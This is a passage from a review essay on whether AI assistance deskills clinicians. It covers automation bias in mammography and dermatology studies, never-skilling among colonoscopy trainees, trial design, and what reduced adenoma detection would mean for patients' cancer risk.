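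Other researchers test the same readers with and without AI, but in an order that cannot reveal deskilling. In *Comparative analysis of diagnostic performance in mammography*, four readers who had never used AI in routine work read a set of mammograms alone, then read it again with AI at least six weeks later, so their unassisted reading came before any exposure to AI. In October 2026, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* pooled studies of lung nodules on CT that also compare assisted with unassisted reading. Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) make the same comparison in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, with eight participants who were still in training.

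### Searching less when help is on the way

Readers of mammograms have traditionally searched the image unaided, then looked again with the software's marks. In *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) tested whether people search less thoroughly the first time because they know help is coming. The researchers included Johan Hulleman, who was sceptical that doctors could lose skill in three months.

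The 52 participants, all non-experts, searched 100 synthetic images for clusters of microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be an early sign of breast cancer. Each person searched both with and without the promise of computer marks, and the researchers tracked the eye movements of 48 of them. Participants looked at significantly less of the image before the marks appeared than when no marks were coming. The test statistic implies a large effect, with an average drop of about 0.8 standard deviations of the differences between people.

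The software clearly changed how participants searched, but it did not clearly reduce detection. Participants found more of the targets that the software marked than they did without it. For targets that it failed to mark, the two conditions did not differ significantly. Participants could look again after the marks appeared, which may have made up for the hasty first search. They may also have skipped areas where they were unlikely to find anything. With 52 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest drop in detection.

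The experiment supports the idea that people search less when they expect help. It also suggests that their effort can return quickly, because the same people searched more of the image when they knew they were on their own. Reduced effort therefore doesn't easily explain the Polish result, unless months of use had made it a habit. Participants in a single experiment had little time to form one. They also had no professional routine to fall back on, so experts might respond differently.

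Others have asked whether the order of searching is the problem. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports fewer misses when people searched before seeing the computer's marks. An initial search without marks may still be better than none, even if people search less thoroughly when they expect help.

### When the AI is wrong or silent

The most widely cited radiology experiment on wrong AI advice is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from negative through probably benign to highly suggestive of cancer. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the system, and 12 of the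 next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated only two or three of the 12 mammograms correctly, and even the very experienced ones rated fewer than half correctly. This is strong evidence that wrong AI suggestions can lead radiologists to make errors. The size of the drop is a poor estimate of the effect in clinical practice, because the AI was wrong about 30% of the time, which would be far worse than systems in clinical use, and because no patient was at risk.

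The experiment provides no evidence about deskilling because the radiologists had AI assistance for all 50 ratings. It compared ratings made with correct and incorrect suggestions, so part of the gap reflects the help that radiologists got from the correct ones. A rating also counted as correct only if it matched the right category, so a radiologist who chose "probably benign" instead of "benign" would be marked wrong without having overlooked anything. The radiologists had seen only ten of the system's suggestions before the test began, too few to erode their skills.

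A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include unassisted readings. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. Some of the AI's marks pointed to harmless variations in the blood vessels instead of aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. Inexperienced readers rated these cases as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings on their own, but in only 7 of 30 with the false marks. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. Very experienced readers gave 19 such ratings either way. This is more reassuring about experts than Dratsch and colleagues' result, although each figure comes from only 30 readings.

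For a detection task, the more worrying error is the software's failure to mark a cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity for the cancers that the AI missed was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. These readers were professionals, unlike Du-Crow and colleagues' volunteers, but there were only ten of them, and the researchers had deliberately included an unusually large number of AI errors.

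The same readers reached 71% without the AI and 39% with it, so they had the ability to find many of the cancers they missed when using it. The drop resembles skill loss more than any result in the colonoscopy studies does, but the danger here is using a system that is wrong, and switching it off would help.

### The same radiologists with and without older software

Concern about detection software in mammography is much older than today's AI. The US Food and Drug Administration approved a CADe system for mammograms in 1998, and use spread quickly after the public insurer Medicare began paying extra for it in 2002. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) examined 625,625 mammograms read by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009. They used cancer registries to identify which women were diagnosed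 with breast cancer within a year.

Across all the radiologists, CADe made no clear difference. Sensitivity was 85.3% with it and 87.3% without it, and radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. The results for the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CADe are more informative, because differences in skill between radiologists do not affect the comparison. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CADe (95% confidence interval 81.0 to 85.6) and 89.6% without it (86.0 to 93.1). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.53 (0.29 to 0.97), so they were less likely to find a cancer when they had CADe.

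This could be automation bias. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which radiologists were less likely to judge a visible lesion abnormal if the software had left it unmarked. But radiologists may also have used CADe more often for difficult mammograms, and Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was a subgroup analysis. The confidence interval for the odds ratio also comes close to 1.

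These radiologists did better without the software, so the result is not evidence of deskilling. However, no measurement exists from before they started using it, so their unassisted sensitivity could once have been higher. The typical radiologist in this group used CADe for 93% of mammograms, yet the group found 89.6% of cancers when reading without it. That is at least as good as the 87.3% for all unassisted readings in the study, many of which came from radiologists who never used CADe. If regular use had caused a large loss of skill, the group's unassisted sensitivity should have been lower than that of the others. The comparison is crude because the two sets of radiologists worked at different facilities with different patients, but it is weak evidence against severe deskilling from the older software.

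The evidence from older detection software may not apply to current AI. Lehman and colleagues estimated that, even on the most optimistic view of the old software, a radiologist had to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each additional cancer found. People are unlikely to become dependent on a tool they overrule nearly every time. By contrast, the radiologists in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* agreed with the AI on 84.1% of the scans it flagged for pulmonary embolism and on 97.2% of those it did not. Clinicians have more reason to rely on software that is usually right, so the risk of deskilling may have grown as the technology improved.

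### Skin cancer: faulty advice and a useful lesson

Unlike CADe, dermatology software usually assesses a spot that the clinician has already found suspicious. The clinician photographs the spot through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument with its own light, and the AI estimates what it is. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues, 2020) reports the most informative experiments on how these estimates affect clinicians.

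In one online experiment, 302 people from 41 countries diagnosed images of pigmented skin lesions, choosing from seven possible diagnoses. Just over half were board-certified dermatologists, and most of the others were dermatology residents or general practitioners. They diagnosed each image first alone and then with one of several kinds of support. When the AI showed a probability for each diagnosis, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%, and the least experienced participants gained the most. Accuracy did not improve when the AI showed only the probability that the lesion was malignant, or when it retrieved similar images for comparison.

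Tschandl and colleagues then tested faulty advice on 155 people. For some images, they rearranged the AI's probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked first. The participants' accuracy rose by a median of 9.5 points with the normal AI and fell by a median of 6.3 points with the faulty version, which misled experts too. Participants had given their own answer immediately before seeing the AI's, so the fall shows that some of them abandoned a correct diagnosis. As in the mammography experiments, this is automation bias, since their ability was intact a moment earlier.

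In the main experiment, participants changed 14.7% of the diagnoses they were confident about and 37.5% of the others. Clinicians who lose skill might also lose confidence and so defer to the AI more often, but the experiment could not test this because it did not follow participants over time.

Tschandl and colleagues also ran a teaching experiment in which unassisted diagnosis improved. They had noticed that the AI gave unusual weight to the skin around the lesion when it identified actinic keratoses, rough patches that can turn into skin cancer. Sun damage causes these patches, so the surrounding skin is always damaged too. The researchers suspected that people concentrate on the lesion and miss this clue. After they taught 189 medical students to look for it, the share of pigmented actinic keratoses that the students diagnosed correctly rose from 32.5% to 47.3%.

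The students' accuracy across the 25 test images rose from 55.2% to 59.1%. Six of the images showed actinic keratoses, and a gain of 14.8 points on those six would raise overall accuracy by about 3.6 points. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the condition they had learned about. Practice with the test would probably have raised their scores on other conditions too, so the lesson is the likely cause.

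This experiment is sometimes relevant to the argument that AI can make clinicians better, but the students never used the AI. A teacher told them what researchers had learned by studying it. The result shows that AI can be a source of knowledge that people apply on their own, but it does not show that working with AI every day improves or preserves unassisted skill.

### Later studies of dermatologists with AI

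Researchers have since repeated the comparison several times. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* tested 12 board-certified dermatologists on telling melanomas from ordinary moles, with 100 different images for each. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* tested 41 clinicians with PanDerm, a recent AI model that estimates the probability of each of seven diagnoses. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* pooled the results of ten studies. *Augmenting the accuracy of trainee doctors in diagnosing skin lesions* made the comparison in a real clinic, where trainees gave a first impression of a patient's lesion and could revise it after seeing the AI's three most likely diagnoses.

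| Study | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tschandl and colleagues | Accuracy | 63.6% | 77.0% |
| *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* | Sensitivity for melanoma | 59.4% | 74.6% |
| *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* | Pooled sensitivity | 74.8% | 81.1% |
| *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* | Accuracy | 69% | 80% |
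| *Augmenting the accuracy of trainee doctors in diagnosing skin lesions* | Accuracy of first-choice diagnosis | 46.5% | 58.3% |

Performance was better with AI in all five studies, but in some of them wrong AI advice also led clinicians to abandon correct diagnoses. Each of the 12 dermatologists saw about ten images that they had diagnosed correctly alone but the AI had got wrong, and they switched to the wrong answer on about four of them. In the clinic, the trainees changed their first-choice diagnosis in 41 of 144 cases, and 29 of the new diagnoses were right and 12 were wrong. The number of correct diagnoses rose by only 17, from 67 to 84, so all 12 wrong changes must have replaced a correct answer. Following the AI was still worthwhile overall, because it corrected more than twice as many errors as it introduced.

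In these comparisons, the "without AI" column shows clinicians' accuracy before they see the AI's suggestions, so it is not evidence about their skill after AI is removed. PanDerm raised accuracy by 17 points among the least competent clinicians and by 6 among the most competent, so the least competent would presumably lose the most accuracy if it became unavailable. But a clinician who goes from 69% to 80% with AI and back to 69% without it has lost the AI's help without losing any skill.

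No known study has measured dermatologists before, during and after a period of AI use, so it is unknown whether regular use improves, worsens or has no effect on their performance without it. Most research on skin cancer AI does not even test how clinicians perform with it. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* reviewed 37 papers from 2019 and 93 from 2023, and only three from each year compared dermatologists' performance with and without AI. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* found such a comparison in 11 of 53 studies, and 50 of the 53 used existing data instead of following new patients.

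### How the tasks differ from colonoscopy

There is little direct evidence from radiology and dermatology, so the colonoscopy results are the best available guide to what might happen in those fields. How far they apply depends on the work clinicians do in each field.

During a colonoscopy, a polyp may be visible for only a few seconds, and one behind an unopened fold never appears. A mammogram stays on the screen for as long as the radiologist needs, so they can return to a doubtful area, and they don't have to move a camera to see more of the breast. A brief lapse of attention should therefore do less harm than in colonoscopy, although a radiologist who habitually skips part of the image will still miss any abnormality there.

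Dermatologists also have to search, but mostly before the AI is involved, when they look over the patient's skin and decide which spots to examine more closely. *Man, Machine, or Both?*, a 2026 commentary, points out that participants in reader studies see lesions that someone has already selected, cropped and confirmed. Such studies can measure how well dermatologists recognise a melanoma in a picture, but not whether they have become less likely to notice one on a patient's back.

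The effect of lost skill on patients also depends on how many clinicians examine each case. One endoscopist usually examines the bowel, so nobody else is there to catch what that doctor misses. In British breast screening, two readers normally examine every mammogram, according to *Measuring reader fatigue in the interpretation of screening digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT)*. If each reader found 80% of cancers and their misses were independent, together they would find 96%. If both then lost six percentage points, the pair would still find 93.2%, a drop of less than half that size. In practice, a second reader offers less protection than this because both readers tend to miss the same faint cancers. The protection would weaken further if both came to rely on the same software, and most of it would disappear if AI replaced one of them.

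Clinicians in all three fields learn about their misses slowly, if at all. Overlooked adenomas may take many years to become cancer, and many never do. A dermatologist who mistakes a melanoma for a harmless mole will probably not take a biopsy, so no laboratory result will reveal the error. Breast screening gives somewhat faster feedback. Some missed cancers cause symptoms before the woman's next screening, which in Britain is three years later, and radiologists can then check whether the cancer was visible on the earlier mammogram.

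This feedback is still too sparse to reveal a decline in one radiologist. British readers must interpret at least 5,000 mammograms a year. In a large Swedish screening trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the group without AI had about 6.8 cancers per 1,000 women, counting those found at screening and those diagnosed before the next round. At that rate, a British reader would see about 34 women with cancer in a year. A sensitivity of 74% measured on 34 cancers has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so a six-point drop would be indistinguishable from chance. An endoscopist's ADR is easier to track because about a quarter or more of patients have an adenoma that the doctor can find.

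### What could carry over from colonoscopy

Reduced search effort is the explanation most likely to apply to radiology. It has the best support as a cause of the fall in adenoma detection in the Polish study, if AI was the cause, and Du-Crow and colleagues observed a similar change in people searching breast images. Radiologists who use AI only on some days would be the obvious group to study. But the Polish fall of six percentage points should not be applied to them, because it is a fall in the share of patients found to have at least one adenoma, not in the share of lesions found. Some of it may also reflect colon folds that the doctors did not open, which have no equivalent on a mammogram.

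The Norwegian results could also apply to dermatology. Less experienced endoscopists found more with the software on and returned to about their earlier level without it. In dermatology too, the least experienced clinicians gain the most from AI, so their performance would probably drop when it is switched off. A hospital that saw this drop might wrongly conclude that AI had damaged their skills. Only a measurement from before they used AI could show whether it had.

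The risk that skills decay without practice is less certain, but it may be greater in dermatology than in colonoscopy. A green square shows the endoscopist where to look but leaves the doctor to judge what is there. A list of probable diagnoses also replaces much of that judgement. If skills fade when a machine replaces a person's own thinking, as Macnamara and colleagues argue, dermatologists who routinely consult such a list before deciding for themselves would be at greater risk. Those who decide on a diagnosis first, as participants did in most of the experiments, would keep practising the skill. Nobody has tested whether deciding first makes a difference over months or years.

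Research on British breast screening could avoid the Polish study's problem with changing patients, because readers there are already tested on fixed sets of images. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* explains that they must take part in PERFORMS, a quality assurance scheme in which they interpret mammograms from 60 patients whose diagnoses are known. Many readers have results from before they worked with AI. It may still be possible to test others before they start using it, since only one of the 22 readers in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, published in 2026, had used AI before. If British screening centres adopt AI at different times, researchers could compare the scores of readers who have started using it with those of readers who have not.

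## Clinicians who learn to detect with AI from the start

The endoscopists in the Polish, Norwegian and Japanese studies, including the less experienced Norwegians, had worked without AI before using it. Many trainees now use AI much earlier. *Training future endoscopists*, a 2024 survey of US doctors training in gastroenterology, found that 69.3% of respondents had AI at at least one of their training sites.

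Never-skilling is the failure to acquire an ability because the tool was always present during training. *Neverskilling* (samirgrovermd) describes a trainee who performs nearly all early colonoscopies with CADe on. That trainee seldom searches the bowel alone, may never develop a systematic way to search it, and learns what a good examination is from results that the software helped to produce. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes this from mis-skilling, which means learning the AI's mistakes. For example, a trainee might start to see harmless bumps as polyps because the software keeps marking them.

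Some skills may not be worth learning. As samirgrovermd points out, few teachers would insist that doctors learn to calculate chemotherapy doses by hand, because reliable prescribing systems do it. Learning to find polyps is still worthwhile as long as doctors sometimes have to work without AI, or with AI that misses some polyps.

A before-and-after study can't detect never-skilling because the trainees have no earlier skill to lose. A trainee's unassisted ADR might rise from 20% to 30% over two years and look like good progress, even if conventional training would have raised it to 35%. Researchers therefore have to compare trainees who learned with AI to trainees who learned without it, testing both groups without AI at the same career stage.

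Doctors acquire much of their detection skill during training. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which trainees' miss rate fell below 25% only after about 450 colonoscopies. It also cites research in which detection improved little after training.

### Six endoscopists after their training

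Orzeszko and colleagues at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków compared six endoscopists from a single centre. Three had trained with ENDO-AID, the software used in the other Polish study, and three without AI. Training required at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers used hospital records to examine the first 1,000 colonoscopies each doctor performed without AI after training.

| Measure, without AI | Trained with CADe | Trained conventionally | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
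|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 35.5% | 30.3% | +5.3 points (2.9 to 7.6) |
| Patients with a sessile lesion | 12.5% | 7.1% | +5.4 points (3.8 to 7.0) |
| Patients with an advanced adenoma | 5.1% | 4.6% | +0.5 points (−0.6 to 1.6) |
| Withdrawal time | 9 minutes | 8 minutes | +0.8 minutes (0.6 to 1.0) |

The doctors who had trained with AI found more, which is the opposite of what we would expect from never-skilling. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that they learned to inspect the bowel in detail because of frequent alerts during training. The longer withdrawal time fits this explanation, but it was missing for 38.2% of examinations. It also included any time spent removing polyps, which may explain some of the difference.

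The confidence intervals are much too narrow for a conclusion about AI training because they treat the 6,000 colonoscopies as independent, although the training differed between doctors and there were only six doctors. If the true ADRs of newly trained endoscopists have a standard deviation of five points, two randomly chosen groups of three doctors with identical training would differ by 5.3 points or more about one time in five.

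Ranking the doctors would not settle the question either. There are 20 ways to assign six doctors to two groups of three, one trained with AI and one without, and in two of them the three best performers are in the same group. So even if every doctor trained with AI had outperformed every doctor trained without it, a complete separation between the groups, in either direction, would occur by chance one time in ten.

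The researchers did not randomise the trainees, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Several mentors taught them, and the researchers had no record of their ADRs during training. One unusually good mentor or one talented trainee could account for much of the gap. The researchers also excluded any later colonoscopies with CADe, so some of these doctors may have kept using it between the examinations that were analysed. The registration is weak evidence that the study was planned before the results were known, because the entry reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Implementation of Computer-aided Detection in Training* already states the result in its title.

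Of the six doctors, the three who trained with CADe then reached an average ADR of 35.5% without it, and all six met the minimum quality standards. Learning with the software therefore does not inevitably prevent doctors from learning to find adenomas. A much larger group would be needed to determine how often it helps or harms trainees.

### Radiology residents, tested once

In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi and colleagues studied eight radiology residents in Brescia, four in their first year of training and four in their third. The residents rated how badly COVID-19 had affected the lungs on chest X-rays, giving each of six regions a score from 0 to 3. Each resident scored 50 X-rays without AI, 50 with the AI's scores available on request and 50 with those scores always displayed. When the AI's scores were optional, the residents requested them 70% of the time.

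The unaided residents agreed with each other less. The measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, was 0.665 without AI (0.57 to 0.76), 0.788 with AI on request and 0.813 when the AI was always visible (0.74 to 0.87). Residents' scores were also closer to an expert consensus when they had AI. Both improvements could come from copying the AI, because residents who follow the same suggestion will agree with each other, and this system was more accurate than the average radiologist.

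The unaided scores come from the same experiment as the assisted ones, and the researchers did not test the residents again after a period of working with AI. Savardi and colleagues use "resilience to deskilling" to mean the ability to overcome the AI's errors, which is closer to resisting automation bias. When the AI's total score was wrong by more than 3 points out of 18, the residents' own scores were wrong by an average of 2.88 points with AI on request and 2.75 with it always visible. It is encouraging that they did not fully adopt the AI's worst mistakes, but this reveals little about what they were learning.

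### What trainees find while the software is on

There is much stronger evidence that CADe helps trainees while they are using it. Altal and colleagues pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients. The doctors ranged from complete novices to independent endoscopists who had done fewer than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Outcome | Difference with CADe on (95% confidence interval) | Relative change (95% confidence interval) |
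|---|---|---|
| ADR | +6.9 points (2.7 to 11.0) | 1.17 times (1.07 to 1.29) |
| ADR in the right side of the bowel | +8.2 points (4.6 to 11.7) | 1.31 times (1.14 to 1.50) |
| Patients with an advanced adenoma | +0.2 points (−2.2 to 2.6) | 0.97 times (0.73 to 1.29) |

Without the one trial of independent endoscopists, the gain in ADR was 6.2 points (0.9 to 11.5). The gain could still vary considerably between training programmes, and Altal and colleagues estimate that a new trial could find anything from a 5% relative decrease to a 46% relative increase. *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training* reports that beginners gained more than intermediate trainees in the Hong Kong trial, but the gain did not rise or fall steadily with experience across the five trials.

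None of these trials later tested the doctors without AI. Suppose trainees find adenomas in 38% of patients when working without AI and in 45% when using it. By the end of their training, their unassisted rate might be 43% because the AI taught them what to look for, or 33% because they relied on it. The trial would have reported the same gain of seven percentage points in both cases.

The researchers mostly randomised patients rather than trainees, so the same trainee could use CADe for one patient and not for the next. If using the software changed the trainee's skill, the change would affect results for both the CADe and control patients, and comparing the two groups would show little of it.

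A high ADR during training normally predicts a high ADR afterwards, but that link comes from trainees who found adenomas without AI. An editorial quoted by Calafiore warns that CADe could become a crutch for trainees and hide a lack of skill until the tool is removed.

### AI as a teacher

The simplest argument for training with AI is that trainees see more lesions. At the pooled gain of 6.9 percentage points, a trainee who performs 500 colonoscopies would find adenomas in about 35 more patients. The software also marks a polyp while it is still on the screen, so the trainee can study it and a supervisor can explain why it was easy to miss. Orzeszko and colleagues compare this to having a good mentor, and cite research in which trainees found more adenomas when their supervisors were good at finding them.

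They even see a benefit in false alarms, because checking each one gives trainees practice in telling polyps from normal lining. This is plausible if trainees check carefully and learn the answer. In the Hong Kong trial, however, trainees' rate of removing tissue that was neither cancerous nor precancerous was 52.1% with CADe and 35.0% without it. Many evidently treated harmless tissue as suspicious. The laboratory report would correct them only if they read it and remembered what the tissue had looked like.

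Studies of image reading give the idea some support. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a 2025 review, describes two studies of medical students. In one, students became better at identifying hip fractures after training with AI. In the other, AI made no significant difference to how well students read chest X-rays, but they practised on only 15 cases, compared with 100 in the hip study, and their software was less accurate. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes 12 radiology residents who learned to assess breast ultrasound images. After training, the average score was 52 for those who had learned with computer assistance, 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who had studied alone.

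In these examples, a student looking at a still image can decide on an answer before seeing the AI's, and then learn whether the two agree. In a live colonoscopy, however, the green square may appear before the trainee has had a chance to notice the polyp, so the trainee finds out where the polyp is but not whether they would have seen it. Running the software on a recording of an unassisted examination would provide that feedback, but too late to help the patient if the supervisor had also missed the polyp.

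### Waiting for the box

In their 2025 letter about the Polish deskilling study, Levartovsky and Kopylov argue that endoscopists with AI look for the software's marks instead of polyps. They warn that trainees who learn this way might never develop the search pattern of the best endoscopists, and would miss lesions that the software also misses. They add that current devices do not warn a doctor who has left part of the lining unexposed or withdrawn the colonoscope too quickly.

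Their main evidence on search patterns is the eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues. It did not follow anyone through training, so it supports the first step of the argument better than the second. The point about warnings also does not apply to every system. In one of the trials that Altal and colleagues pooled, the system marked polyps and also gave novices feedback on withdrawal speed and exposure of the lining. Such a system could teach part of the search that ordinary CADe leaves to the trainee.

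Levartovsky and Kopylov are also concerned about sessile serrated lesions. In the Hong Kong trial, trainees found them in 8 of 386 patients examined with CADe and 7 of 380 examined without it. At that rate, about 2%, a trainee would find them in only about ten patients over 500 colonoscopies. Trainees therefore get very little practice at recognizing these lesions, and CADe did not clearly give them more. A trainee who had come to treat any area CADe did not mark as normal would be especially likely to overlook them.

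The only data on what happens after training suggest the opposite. Orzeszko and colleagues' AI-trained doctors found sessile lesions in 12.5% of patients, compared with 7.1% for the other doctors. The paper uses both "sessile" and "serrated" for these lesions, so the category may be broader than the one in the letter. The result also depends on six doctors. It does not support the fear about serrated lesions, but it is too weak to rule that fear out.

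The disagreement affects when trainees should start using AI. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (2026) suggests restricting access until they have basic competence. But *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes research on learning in which guidance helps beginners and can hinder people who are already skilled. If that applies to CADe, it may be most useful at the beginning of training. In the US survey, 43.2% of the trainees favoured introducing AI in the second year.

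### A trial of trainees instead of patients

A randomised trial of trainees could settle much of this. One group would train with CADe on, one would train without it, and a third could start without it and add it after 250 colonoscopies, to test the argument about timing. Each hospital would have trainees in every group, so that a single good mentor could not explain a difference between the groups. All trainees would perform the same number of supervised colonoscopies.

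Everyone would then work without AI for a fixed period. An expert who did not know how the trainee had learned would immediately repeat some of the examinations to count the adenomas and serrated lesions the trainee had missed. The researchers would also measure how much of the lining each trainee exposed, and use a fixed set of video clips to distinguish poor recognition from poor searching. A second test a year later would show whether any gap had closed with practice.

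The number of trainees in a trial matters more than the number of colonoscopies each performs. If true ADRs again have a standard deviation of five points and each trainee performs 200 unassisted colonoscopies, a trial would need about 24 trainees per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. With 1,000 colonoscopies each, it would still need about 18 per group. Few hospitals train that many endoscopists at once, so several hospitals would have to take part.

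Testing trainees without AI after randomised training is feasible on a smaller scale. *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students* (2026) describes an experiment in which 82 students were randomly assigned to an hour of training with or without AI, then tested without it the next day. A trial of endoscopists would need a much longer interval, because the concern is habits that form over hundreds of examinations.

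A randomised trial listed by Syfrah comes close to what is needed. It is for endoscopy trainees with no previous structured exposure to CADe. Its main outcome is the share of adenomas they miss, measured at the end of the first year and again after the groups training with and without AI swap. The first measurement is more valuable because both groups will have trained with AI after the swap. It will measure unassisted skill only if both groups take the end-of-year test with the software off.

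## What lost detection would cost patients, and when AI still helps overall

A missed adenoma harms a patient only if it later becomes cancer, and many never do. Whether patients are better off with CADe therefore depends on how much detecting adenomas lowers their cancer risk, how much the software improves detection while it is on, and how often their doctors work without it.

### What a percentage point of ADR is worth

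The usual estimate of how detection rates affect patients comes from Corley, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Adenoma detection rate and risk of colorectal cancer and death*. They counted 712 interval cancers, which appear after a colonoscopy that found no cancer and before the next one is due, and 147 of these were fatal. Each additional percentage point in adenoma detection rate (ADR) was associated with a 3% lower risk of interval cancer (hazard ratio 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 0.98). A hazard ratio compares how often an event happens over time in two groups.

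If the relationship also works in reverse, a six-point fall like the one in Poland would increase the risk by 20% (1 ÷ 0.97⁶ = 1.20). The limits of the interval give a range of 13% to 28%.

The absolute numbers are smaller than this suggests. Corley and colleagues divided patients into fifths by their doctor's ADR and found 8.0 interval cancers per 10,000 person-years in the middle fifth (equivalent to following 10,000 people for one year each). At that rate, about five of the 648 Polish patients examined without AI after its introduction would develop an interval cancer within ten years, and a 20% increase would add about one more.

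Even that may be too high, because the estimate comes from comparing different doctors. A doctor with a high ADR may also remove polyps more completely, which would protect patients regardless of how many adenomas the doctor finds. If that doctor's ADR then dropped by six points, the doctor would still remove polyps as completely, and the risk might rise by less than 20%.

Studies of doctors whose adenoma detection rate (ADR) changed avoid part of this problem. In Poland's national screening programme, *Increased Rate of Adenoma Detection Associates With Reduced Risk of Colorectal Cancer* (2017) linked a rise in a doctor's ADR to a lower risk of interval cancer (hazard ratio 0.63, 0.45 to 0.88). Differences in general skill between doctors therefore probably don't explain the whole link, although doctors who raise their ADR may also improve in other ways.

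A later Polish study, *Adenoma Detection Rates by Physicians and Subsequent Colorectal Cancer Risk* (Pilonis, Spychalski and colleagues, 2025), also looked at doctors who improved, and suggests that the benefit levels off. Healio (2025) reports that their patients had fewer cancers if the doctor had started with an ADR below 26%, but that improvement made no difference to cancer incidence if the doctor had started higher.

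If 26% were a real threshold, the final ADR would matter more than the size of the drop. Centre 3 in the study by Budzyń and colleagues had the largest drop, but its ADR was still 27.6% afterwards. Centre 1 had a smaller drop but ended at 21.0%, so its patients might have lost more protection. This is only a rough guide, because Pilonis and colleagues studied screening, while Budzyń and colleagues studied patients who came for other reasons. Nobody appears to have followed the patients of doctors whose ADR fell.

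There is also some evidence against a plateau. In Taiwan's screening programme, hospitals with high ADRs examined 29.0% of patients but accounted for 11.8% of later interval cancers, according to *Interval Colorectal Cancers in a Fecal Immunochemical Test–Based Screening Program* (2025). Hospitals in the middle group examined 48.5% and accounted for 43%. The programme's average ADR doubled between 2004 and 2019, so examinations at high-ADR hospitals were probably more recent on average. Better equipment or shorter follow-up could therefore explain part of the difference.

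The other reason for doubt is that detection of advanced adenomas did not measurably fall in Poland, so the missed adenomas may have been mostly small ones, which seldom become cancer. If so, the six-point drop in detection would harm patients much less than the 3% rule implies.

The extra adenomas that AI finds are also mostly small, so the same discount has to apply to them. At 3% per point, a gain of 8.1 points would reduce interval cancer by 22%. It would be inconsistent to count lost points as future cancers but dismiss gained points as trivial polyps, or the reverse.

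### How much AI adds while it is on

In the meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, CADe raised ADR by 8.1 percentage points. In a larger meta-analysis that Zhou summarises, covering 44 trials and more than 36,000 patients, ADR rose by almost the same amount, from 36.7% without CADe to 44.7% with it. Detection of advanced neoplasia, which combines advanced adenomas and cancers, rose from 11.5% to 12.7% in the 22 trials that reported it.

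The gain also depends on the product. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (2026), which covers 48 trials, estimates that ENDO-AID multiplies ADR by 1.26 and GI Genius by 1.15. At the Polish centres, which used ENDO-AID, ADR was only 1.13 times as high on days with AI as on days without it.

Several recent trials found smaller gains than the pooled figure. *Efficacy of Computer‐Aided Detection System on Adenomatous and Serrated Lesion Detection During Colonoscopy* (Sekiguchi, Chang and colleagues, 2025) was led from Tokyo and had centres in Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, Thailand, Hong Kong and Singapore. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) covered four Taiwanese hospitals that already had high detection rates. *Artificial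 intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* (Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues, 2026) involved experienced doctors in Germany. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* (2024) covered seven hospitals in Europe and Canada. The intervals for the Asia-Pacific trial and the European and Canadian trial are calculated from their published rates.

| Trial | Patients | ADR with CADe | ADR without CADe | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
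|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 1,373 | 54.7% | 53.9% | +0.8 (−4.5 to 6.1) |
| Taiwan | 1,356 | 58.5% | 53.3% | +5.2 (−0.1 to 10.5) |
| Germany | 914 | 34.5% | 32.9% | +1.6 (−4.5 to 7.7) |
| Europe and Canada | 497 | 38.4% | 37.7% | +0.7 (−7.8 to 9.2) |

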